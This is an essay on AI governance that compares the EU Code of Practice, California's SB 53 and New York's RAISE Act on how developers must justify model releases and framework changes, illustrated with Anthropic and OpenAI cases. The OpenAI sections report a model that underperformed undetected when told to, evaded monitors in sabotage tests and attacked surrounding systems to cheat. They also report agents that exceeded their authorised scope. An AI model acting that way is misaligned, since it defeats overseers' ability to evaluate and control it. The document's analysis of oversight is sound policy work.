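The failure conditions hold the company to the reasons it gave for releasing the model. If it relies on closing gaps in its filters within a day, one condition should be that a gap stays open longer. If it relies on vetting its customers, another should be evidence that an unvetted group has obtained access. A condition such as "if the risk increases materially" would add nothing, because the company would have to redo the whole judgment to find out whether the condition had been met.

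Measure 7.2 requires less information about the decision itself. The company must describe how it made the decision and what part outsiders played. The measure does not expressly require the company to report disagreement among its staff or to explain why it rejected alternatives such as waiting. An account that left out a serious objection from the head of safety would be poor, but it might still count as a description of how the company decided.

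The company must also send evidence for its argument, so the Model Report resembles a safety case, the structured argument that companies in some other industries must write before operating hazardous equipment. Under Measure 7.3, the company must send the AI Office all the test results relevant to understanding the risks, an explanation of how testers ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The company must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. If it plans heavy further training, it can hardly justify a margin of only one point for later improvement. If no outside evaluator tested the model, the company must justify that too. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail where their capacity requires it.

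### When the reasons stop holding

Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for releasing the model has been materially undermined. Such grounds include the occurrence of a listed failure condition, a material change in the model's capabilities or uses, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and developments that suggest the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

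For example, if a gap in the biology model's filters stays open for more than a day, the company must repeat the full assessment and revise its report. If it no longer finds the risk acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. The company therefore cannot keep relying on reasons it knows have failed, although the failure condition does not automatically force a recall.

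The deadline depends on what prompted the update. After an outside event, the company should finish within a reasonable time of learning about it. If the company changes the model in a way that triggers an update, it must complete the assessment and the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send an updated version at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one it has already assessed. Each update includes a log of what changed and why.

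Under Measure 7.7, a company must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The company may redact only what national security law requires. It must send later updates within five business days of approving them internally. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes to the wider risk landscape, but the test logs and model description can wait for the full report.

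The company can release the model without the AI Office's approval. The Office may receive the reasons on the same day that customers start using the model, and the company does not have to wait for a reply.

### What a transparency report can leave out

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to account publicly for a model's release in a transparency report, which they must publish by the time they release the model. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to comply with its framework.

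The company with the biology model would not have to explain in its transparency report why it set the limit at 70%, whether it allowed for mistakes in its tests, or how it weighed faster medical research against the danger of misuse. It could also omit who made the final decision, whether anyone objected, whether it considered waiting, and what would make it withdraw the model. It would not have to state that it found the remaining risk acceptable unless its own framework required that finding.

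Three ways of explaining the same release to vetted laboratories show the difference. The shortest is:

> We assessed the model's biological risks under our framework and found them acceptable.

A company might argue that "acceptable" summarises a result. But the sentence does not mention outside evaluators or any other steps the company took under its framework, so it would probably fall short of both state laws as well as the Code. A fuller version reads:

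> The model scored 62% on our laboratory-troubleshooting test. Our framework sets a tier at 70%. Two outside teams took part in the testing. Before release, we reviewed the results, strengthened the filters and limited access to vetted laboratories.

If the company dealt with the other catastrophic risks in the same way, this would probably satisfy SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would not satisfy Measure 7.2, because it has no safety margin, no failure conditions and no real account of the decision. Readers would probably assume that the model was below the tier, although the company had privately treated it as having scored 73%. If omitting that figure left readers with a materially false impression, it could raise a question under the states' bans on misleading statements. A company that had never calculated a margin would not have this problem, and neither state requires it to calculate one.

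The most complete version gives the argument:

> The model scored 62%. Our last three models gained up to 6 points when we tested them further and up to 5 points from later improvements. We therefore treat this model's score as 73% and have applied the safeguards for our 70% tier. Outside testers defeated the filters in three days. We have closed that gap and expect others, but in ten drills our monitoring team blocked every new method within 24 hours. Our reasoning would fail if a method worked for longer than that, if an unvetted group obtained access, or if the adjusted score reached our next tier at 85%. The head of safety recommended a limited release, and the chief executive approved it. One outside team had asked for two more weeks of testing, which we completed before the decision.

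This covers in outline everything that Measure 7.2 requires, though a real Model Report would need much more detail and would also have to address the other systemic risks and the overall risk. It would also satisfy the state laws, which do not require most of it. A reader who thinks the company made the wrong decision can now say which assumption they dispute. For example, the drills may have been too easy, or 24 hours may be long enough for an attacker to get what he needs.

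### What the public can learn from Anthropic

Full Model Reports are not public. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and lets them remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must describe the assessment results and safeguards at a high level, but the measure does not list the reasons for proceeding among the required contents. A published summary could therefore resemble the middle version above, even if the AI Office had received the longest one. Comparing companies' public accounts with Measure 7.2 shows what outsiders can learn, but not whether the companies have met their duties to the AI Office.

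Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 explains why the company judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing new weapons. Anthropic held its judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It released Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards that it had already used for an earlier Fable model, and only vetted people and organisations have direct access to Mythos 5.1.

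This gives outsiders part of a justification by telling them what Anthropic thinks the model still cannot do and why that matters. Under the Code, Anthropic would also have to set a safety margin that accounts for its uncertainty, by explaining how much more capable the model might be than the tests suggested and whether a model that capable would reach CB-2. Setting this margin is harder than in the 70% example because no single score shows whether a model can replace a leading specialist.

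MCNAIR, which assessed the public evidence for Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.1, noted that the judgment depended on human-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that it identified was a task in designing RNA sequences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Tests with people probably address the real question more directly than automated tests do. But they are slow and expensive, so a company would struggle to repeat them each time it changed a model, as the Code's rules on updates might require.

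The threshold is also open to dispute. In May, Anthropic changed its description of the danger behind CB-2. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the old description covered models that significantly help threat actors in general, while the new one covers only models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. He called the new threshold strictly harder to reach and doubted that a shortage of leading specialists was the only obstacle that mattered.

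The change may have affected a decision about Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic judged that the model was below CB-2, but said that without its safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That finding might have put Mythos 5 over the threshold under the older description. Anthropic could answer that almost any capable model helps an attacker somewhat, and that a threshold should identify the help that makes a new weapon possible. Measure 4.1 would require Anthropic to justify the threshold this way to the AI Office, because being below a threshold is reassuring only if the threshold is set correctly.

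Anthropic also justifies some releases by comparing the new model with earlier ones. In July 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed very little risk from misalignment. Part of its reasoning was that Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low risk. Anthropic later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, and treated it as having reached CB-1.

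The Code permits a similar shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but the company must justify both the choice of reference model and the claimed similarity. Comparisons save work and are reasonable when the earlier assessment was sound, but one mistake can affect several releases. If Anthropic found that it had underestimated the risk of Fable 5, its conclusion about Opus 5 would lose much of its support. A Model Report that relied on such a comparison should therefore list a serious flaw in the earlier assessment among its failure conditions.

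Anthropic publishes some of its reasoning in risk reports, separate from its system cards. In one such report, it wrote that the cards analyse "some dimensions of risk" and that the risk reports go further. It expects to publish these reports every three to six months. A periodic report can cover risks that arise from several models together. But someone who wants to know why Anthropic released a particular model may have to read two documents published months apart, whereas the AI Office is entitled to the reasons when the model goes on the market.

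### What the public can learn from OpenAI

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI treated the highest threshold in its Preparedness Framework as possibly reached before it had proof, which served as an informal safety margin. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, and two days later the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

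The evidence about the model's capabilities is detailed. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

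OpenAI says such a model could cause severe harm if a malicious person used it or if the model itself took unauthorised action. It describes safeguards and test results for each risk. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

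The post does not explain how these results justify the word "sufficiently". A refusal rate of 91.5% means that the model failed to refuse 8.5% of the prohibited requests. OpenAI has further safeguards, such as separate misuse classifiers, but the post does not estimate how many dangerous requests would get past all of them or say what figure would have been too high. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol shows improvement, but Astra is also more capable, so each failure could do more damage. OpenAI describes no safety margin to help readers weigh these effects.

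OpenAI's later disclosures make the missing margin more important. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was generally less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. Even so, if a model can hide its abilities, its developer has a reason to allow a larger margin for under-elicitation. That ability also makes the clean result in the cheating test somewhat less reassuring, since good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model may know it is being tested.

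OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem on September 9, six days after the release. The change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records a revision explaining that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh the results alongside OpenAI's findings on how far the model recognises tests. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. If a signatory had justified a release by assuming that people would use the model for short, supervised tasks, a product like this might count as a material change in use and require a new assessment under Measure 7.6. *Path to Astra* does not list the conditions under which OpenAI's reasoning would fail, so outsiders cannot tell whether always-on agents would meet them.

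The post also gives little information about how the company made the decision. OpenAI describes delaying parts of Astra's development and first limiting its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It also accepted safeguards that, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported, might stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. But the post does not disclose who approved the release, what the company's Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether outside testers changed anyone's mind.

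Astra also illustrates the Code's requirement to keep a tier defined above the one a model has reached. Astra met the Critical threshold, so it has probably also reached the matching top tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. If so, the Code requires OpenAI to define a further tier and justify it to the AI Office. Without it, the company would have no stated limit for judging the next, more capable model.

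### Decisions not to release

Measure 7.2 of the Code covers "Reasons for proceeding", and a company does not have to send a Model Report about a model it keeps off the market. The states' transparency reports are also due only when a developer deploys a model. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. None of these reporting duties required OpenAI to explain that decision, although the Code has separate rules on internal use and on keeping records of key decisions.

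This difference makes sense because the public bears the risk of a release, while the company bears most of the cost of holding a model back. A duty to explain every cancelled release might also discourage caution, especially if the explanation revealed a weakness the company had not yet fixed.

If the AI Office receives reasons only when a company has found the risks acceptable, it cannot easily tell whether the company's criteria ever stop a release. OpenAI released Astra and held back GPT-6.1 Astra within the same month. The AI Office would probably learn more about how much risk OpenAI accepts from an explanation of why it treated the two models differently than from either decision alone.

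## Explaining changes to a framework and departures from it

A company whose own framework would prevent a release can change the framework instead of holding the model back. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code all allow this if the company explains the change, but they differ on which changes need an explanation, who receives it and when.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify a changed framework within 30 days only if the change is a "material modification". In AGORA's copy of the act, a large frontier developer must also review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The New York State Senate's final text of the RAISE Act has the same rules. New York's DIGIT may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, which would give the state its own copy of each version.

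Measure 1.3 of the Code, in the text by Samwald and colleagues, requires a changelog for every update, including smaller ones. The changelog must describe how and why the company changed the framework, with a version number and a date. The company must give the AI Office unredacted access to the update within five business days of approving it internally.

Neither state specifies what a justification must contain. An honest statement such as "We changed this clause because it was delaying our releases" would count. Giving a false reason is riskier, because the ban on misleading statements covers statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. But the attorney general would probably need internal messages or a witness to show that the published reason was not the real one.

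### Which changes are material

SB 53 does not define "material modification". The company first decides whether a change is material, and the attorney general can challenge that decision in court. A judge might borrow from American securities law, which treats a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. By analogy, a change to a framework would be material if it would probably matter to someone judging how the company manages catastrophic risk.

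Suppose the company with the biology model has promised that two outside teams will each spend 100 hours attacking its filters. Cutting this to 50 hours would be material on almost any test, while renaming the committee that reads the teams' reports would not be. Replacing "outside teams" with "independent teams" is harder to classify, because this one-word change might let the company use its own staff from another department. The company could also cut the promise by five hours at a time, reach 50 hours in ten steps, and argue that no single step was material. A court could consider the steps together, although the act does not require this. The Code avoids this problem by requiring reasons for every update.

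In May 2025, before SB 53 became law, Anthropic made a short but important change of this kind to its voluntary policy. Its ASL-3 security standard protects the weights of models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The update excluded all sophisticated insiders, in the same month that Anthropic first put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explained that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. Because Anthropic gave these reasons instead of saying only that it had "clarified" the standard, a reader can dispute them, for instance by asking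 what happens if one thief publishes the weights.

A company with a vaguer framework has less to explain. If it has promised only "proportionate" safeguards, it can reduce outside testing from 100 hours to 20 without changing the framework's text, so it has no modification to justify. The duty to justify changes is therefore most burdensome for companies that made specific promises, which gives their lawyers another reason to avoid such promises.

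Reinterpreting a clause can have the same effect as amending it. OpenAI read its safeguards against misalignment as applying only to models with long-range autonomy, without changing the text of its Preparedness Framework. Under SB 53, a company breaks the law if it adopts an untenable reading of its binding framework, but it does not have to justify a reading that is merely convenient.

### Changing the rule before explaining it

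SB 53's deadline lets a company act on a new rule in its framework before anyone outside the company has seen it. Suppose the biology company cuts its promised testing from 100 hours to 50 on March 1, releases the model on March 10 after 60 hours of testing, and publishes the new framework with a justification on March 31.

The company would argue that it followed the framework in force on March 10. The act gives it 30 days to publish a modification it has already made, which suggests that the modification can take effect before it is published. The attorney general could answer that the act requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a single framework, and that the only one on the company's website on March 10 contained the 100-hour commitment. The attorney general's reading fits the act's purpose better, since outsiders cannot check compliance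 with a rule they have not seen, but the text does not settle the question.

The transparency report, due by March 10, must summarise the steps the company took to fulfil its framework. If the report said the company had followed its framework but didn't mention the amendment, readers would compare that claim with the 100-hour promise and draw the wrong conclusion. The company would be safer publishing the report and the amendment together.

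Amending the framework after release would help even less. If the company released the model on March 1 and cut the promise to 50 hours on March 5, it would already have broken the 100-hour rule, and nothing in SB 53 makes a modification retroactive.

Companies can close the gap themselves. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer revisits and updates it, and the developer must follow the procedure it writes there, as it must any other clause. Anthropic's voluntary policy could serve as a model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic then publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. If the biology company had put that publication rule in its binding framework, it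 could not have relied on the 50-hour promise on March 10.

The Code has a shorter gap of the same kind, because the five business days start when the company approves the update. A signatory must approve its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, but Measure 1.3 does not repeat this rule for updates. If the rule covers them, a signatory cannot relax a limit just before a release. The Code's recitals support applying the rule to updates, because they direct signatories to interpret each measure in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

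### Recording departures

A company might also break a rule without changing it. Suppose one of the biology company's outside teams stops after 80 hours because two of its members fall ill, and the company releases the model anyway. This breaches SB 53 even if the company had a good reason. The act does not require the company to report the breach, but the company must not claim that it complied.

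The Code requires signatories to look for departures from their frameworks. A signatory must assess its framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that its staff are not following it. The assessment must cover any departures since the previous assessment and the reasons for them. If these suggest that staff might depart from the framework again, the signatory must plan how to prevent it.

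Such a record could show a pattern that nobody would see in a single case. If the biology company cut its testing short before three releases in one year, either its release schedule is too tight or the 100-hour rule is unrealistic. The record could also show that the departures together amounted to a new, unwritten rule, even though each had a respectable reason.

The AI Office may not see this record unless it asks for it. Measure 1.4 requires signatories to send the framework and its updates, but does not mention the assessments. Signatories must separately track their key decisions so they can show the AI Office, on request, that they have followed the Code. A list of a company's own breaches could also be used as evidence against it, so staff have a reason to call a departure an interpretation.

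A company could instead draft its rule so that an explained departure is not a breach. Anthropic promises in its policy that its practices will match the safeguards described in its risk reports, or that it will track and report noteworthy deviations. In a binding framework, a clause like this would let the company either follow the described practice or explain why it had not. The attorney general would then have to show that the company had failed to report the deviation. This duty is weaker, but companies might be more candid under it than under a rule that makes every departure they admit a breach.

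### Whether a company may weaken its framework

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not prohibit a company from weakening its framework. The company must justify the change, and the new version must still cover the ten required subjects, but the company can commit to less on each subject than it did before.

The Code is stricter because it requires an updated framework to remain "at least state-of-the-art". Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice, meaning the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available at the time. If the biology company dropped outside testing while its competitors kept it, the AI Office could argue that the new framework no longer met this standard.

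The argument would be harder to make if all the major companies abandoned outside testing together. Best practice depends on what providers accept, so the industry can lower it. The reference to research offers some protection, because the AI Office could still point to any published studies showing that outside teams found gaps that company staff had missed.

The state-of-the-art requirement also does little to stop a company from accepting more risk. The biology company could keep the best available test and raise its limit from 70% to 80%. It would then have to justify the new limit under Measure 4.1, and Measure 4.2 would still forbid it to proceed unless it found the risks acceptable. A signatory can change what it considers acceptable, but it cannot remove that condition by editing its framework, because it is in the Code itself.

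### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards that each would require, called AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy's second major version, in October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which Anthropic withdrew in February 2026.

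Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's plans for itself, which don't depend on what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it writes that it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The two differ substantially for models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither ordinary use of such models nor theft of their weights will make these teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting them.

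Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay in some circumstances. It covers "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| If Anthropic lacks adequate safeguards for a highly capable model and... | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| no competitor will soon have such a model | Pause | Delay for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
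| every competitor with such a model can show strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction |
| a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind | Pause | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic must have clear evidence for the circumstances in the first row and strong evidence for those in the second. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and says it will then use its best judgment. The last row describes the case where a company would be under the most pressure to proceed.

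### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act,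 but the uncertain results weakened its case, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

Anthropic doubted that any company could meet the highest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of its policy.

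These reasons support different changes. Ambiguous thresholds are a reason to rewrite the thresholds, but a weaker reason to stop promising a pause, since Anthropic says it had already been applying safeguards as a precaution whenever it could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Only the argument about competitors bears directly on the pause. It holds only if Anthropic's absence from the frontier would do more harm than its presence, which depends on how much its safety research helps and how much its own models spur competitors to move faster. Anthropic estimates neither in the announcement. It is also a poor judge of the question, because the answer it reached favours its business.

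Holden Karnofsky defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset at the loss of "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it is less reassuring to anyone who relied on the policy. A pledge to pause is useful mainly when competition gives a developer reason not to pause, and on Karnofsky's account the pledge had been weakest in that situation from the start.

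Anthropic could reply that an honest promise it can keep is better than an impressive one it would abandon under pressure. Version 3.0 also added duties that apply when the risk from the industry's models is high and Anthropic proceeds partly because competitors would create much of that risk anyway. Anthropic must then explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits justify proceeding, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about competitors plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, instead of only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

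### What a legal duty would have added

According to Anthropic, SB 53's duty to justify changes did not apply, because the company had designated a different document as its framework under the act. A footnote in version 3.0 leaves the statutory definition of catastrophic risk to separate compliance documents. But even if the duty had applied, it would have changed little. Anthropic published the new policy and a long explanation on the day the policy took effect, 30 days before California's deadline. The act would not have allowed the attorney general to reject the reasons as inadequate or restore the pledge.

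A court might still have had to decide how specific a justification must be. Anthropic's announcement describes the restructuring at length but never uses the word "pause". Readers learn only from the policy itself that the company no longer promises to meet its strictest standards regardless of what others do. The policy's changelog covers version 3.0 in two sentences, which describe it as a comprehensive rewrite and link to the announcement, whereas the entry for version 2.0 explained eleven changes under separate headings. Anthropic's list of versions offers a marked-up comparison for several smaller updates but none for version 3.0, so the largest change is the hardest to trace line by line. SB 53 requires a justification for "that modification", and a company that rewrites everything at once could try to justify the rewrite as a whole without addressing a particular commitment it dropped.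 The Code makes this harder by requiring a description of both how and why the framework changed.

According to the contents page of version 3.4, Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy by July 8, 2026, and the policy still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Revisions have come roughly once a month, so outsiders who want to hold the company to its rules must first establish which rules applied on the day of a decision.

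In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, too, would rewrite its safety rules, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rewrite that follows an incident is easier to assess than one that anticipates future competition, because outsiders can ask whether the new rules would have prevented what happened. SB 53 would require OpenAI to justify any material change to its Frontier Governance Framework, even one that made the framework stricter, but not a change to its voluntary Preparedness Framework alone. The Code also requires signatories such as OpenAI to assess their frameworks sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are not acceptable. OpenAI would then have to record whether its staff had followed the old rules, which would help show whether the rules themselves were at fault.

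### Clauses that depend on competitors

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

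The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it requires little. If the biology company tests its filters for 100 hours and a competitor tests for 60, the company could cut its testing to 61 hours and remain the more protective of the two. A third company could then cite both to justify relaxing its own safeguards. The condition about overall risk does more to prevent this, but the company relaxing its safeguards decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

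A clause that allows a company to relax its safeguards when a competitor does can also let the company avoid the duty to justify changes under SB 53. If the clause is already in a binding framework, the company can use it without modifying the framework. The public would then get an explanation only if the clause promised one, as OpenAI's does. To ensure an explanation, a legislature would have to require one whenever a company relaxes a safeguard, whether or not it edits the framework.

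When a company cites competition, it makes a factual claim about a competitor's safeguards. Outsiders can check part of that claim, because SB 53 makes competitors publish frameworks and summaries of their assessments. The company also predicts that holding back would not help. For the biology model, it might argue that an attacker refused by its filters would use a competitor's unguarded model. That could be true of determined attackers, but others might use only the product they already have, and the competitor might fix its filters a month later.

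A model can be unsafe even if the developer's argument from competition is correct. Anthropic accepts this in its policy and promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk that other developers already create. Similarly, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information only if that information is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A risk can therefore fall outside the act because similar dangerous instructions appear in a textbook, but not because a competitor's chatbot provides them.

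The Code leaves a signatory somewhat more room to argue. When analysing a risk, the signatory may consider what other models on the market can do, and it might conclude that its own model adds little. But it must still find its own model's risks acceptable before it proceeds. It also cannot use a competitor's dangerous model as the reference for calling its own "similarly safe", because it must have no reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

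## Decisions about internal use, confidential reports and stored records

Outsiders find it hardest to review decisions about models that a company uses only internally. A developer may use a model for months to write code, analyse experiments or help train a successor before releasing the model, if it ever does. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) notes that AI companies often run models internally that are more advanced than their public products, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

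Researchers can attack a model's filters, and journalists can compare its behaviour with its system card, only once the model is public. In November 2026 Governor Hochul opened a research centre at Binghamton University to test AI models independently of their developers. But as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and the RAISE Act does not close that gap for unreleased models.

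Internal decisions are also hard to identify because internal use tends to grow gradually, while a release happens on a particular day. Suppose the company with the biology model has trained a more capable successor. In January three researchers try it. In February the whole laboratory uses it to plan experiments, and by April it runs overnight with access to the company's code. A different manager may approve each step, and no step looks as important as a release.

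None of them would require a transparency report either, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act define deploying a model as making it available to a third party. Giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so the company could also share the successor with a testing firm without publishing a report.

### What companies must tell the states

Both acts require a company's framework to describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines that word. The biology company could argue that its use became extensive only in April, when the model gained access to the company's code, and hold its review then.

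According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the developer must also send OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months by default, but the developer can set another reasonable schedule by telling OES in writing. It doesn't need OES's agreement. If a company chose to report once a year, the state would have to argue that the schedule was unreasonable.

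Another difficulty is that the reporting duty covers "any assessment", so a company that has made none has nothing to summarise. The duty to assess comes indirectly, from the company's own framework. If the biology company has promised to assess internal risks every month, it must do so and then report. But if it has promised to assess them "when appropriate", several quarters could pass without a summary.

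Nor does SB 53 list what the summary must contain. A transparency report has to cover the results of the company's assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators, but the act sets no such minimum for internal use. It does not require the company to explain why it considered the use safe enough. A summary might read:

> We assessed the risks of internal use under our framework and found that our controls remained adequate.

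OES would learn almost nothing from that sentence, but it could still violate SB 53. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements is not limited to public documents, so it should cover a confidential summary too. If the company's assessment had found that the successor could disable its monitoring software, the sentence would be hard to defend.

New York gives its regulator more control over timing. In the New York State Senate's text, a developer may depart from the quarterly schedule only if DIGIT agrees. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that the state opened a portal for large developers on November 10, 2026. The Department of Financial Services has set the deadline for the summaries at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to a guide in the National Law Review. The first summaries will therefore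 probably be due by April 30, 2027.

According to WRFA, a local radio station, the governor's announcement described these filings as quarterly "assessments of catastrophic risks". The act requires only summaries of such assessments, and only for risks from internal use of models.

Quarterly reporting can also be slow. If the biology company assessed its successor model on January 5, 2027, when three researchers were using it, DIGIT might not receive the summary until April 30, 115 days later. By then the model would be working overnight with access to the company's code, so even an accurate summary of the January arrangement could be out of date.

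### How the Code treats models in development

The Code does not require a quarterly summary, but it requires more of the company during development. It directs signatories to write frameworks that cover the models they are developing and using as well as those they sell (Samwald and colleagues). Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life. They can schedule lighter evaluations by computing power, stage of development or changes in who has access. The biology company could schedule one for the day it extends access to its successor model from three researchers to the whole laboratory.

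A signatory must carry out a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. A model that stays inside the company may undergo only the lighter evaluations, unless their results show that more are needed. The signatory must still find the risks acceptable before it continues to develop or use the model.

The AI Office receives little of this automatically, because no Model Report is due until the model goes on the market. If the biology company used the successor model for ten months before releasing it, the AI Office might not learn the company's reasons for accepting the risks until then. If the company never released the model, the AI Office would have to ask for those reasons.

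### What stays confidential

California exempts the internal-use summaries from its public records law and requires OES to restrict them to personnel with a specific need to know. A candid summary might explain how a model evaded its monitors, and publishing it would help anyone who wanted to exploit the same weakness. Companies would also probably write less if they expected the summaries to be published. But confidentiality prevents journalists and researchers from comparing what a company told the state with what it told the public.

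It may also keep the summaries from other officials. SB 53 expressly allows OES and the attorney general to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, federal bodies and other state agencies, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. New York's act does allow DIGIT to share them with other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general. Narayan suggests that states could exchange confidential AI safety reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

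New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake. It protects reports on internal use made under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. California's equivalent reference is correct, so New York's drafters probably moved the duty and forgot to change the number. A journalist could argue that the exemption does not cover these reports. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature evidently intended, especially since another clause clearly exempts any copy that DIGIT passes to another agency.

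Companies may also redact the documents they publish, where this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Compare two ways the biology company could describe and justify a redaction:

> Some information has been removed to protect trade secrets.

> We removed descriptions of four methods that defeated our filters, because two still work on other companies' models. The removed text does not change the test results above.

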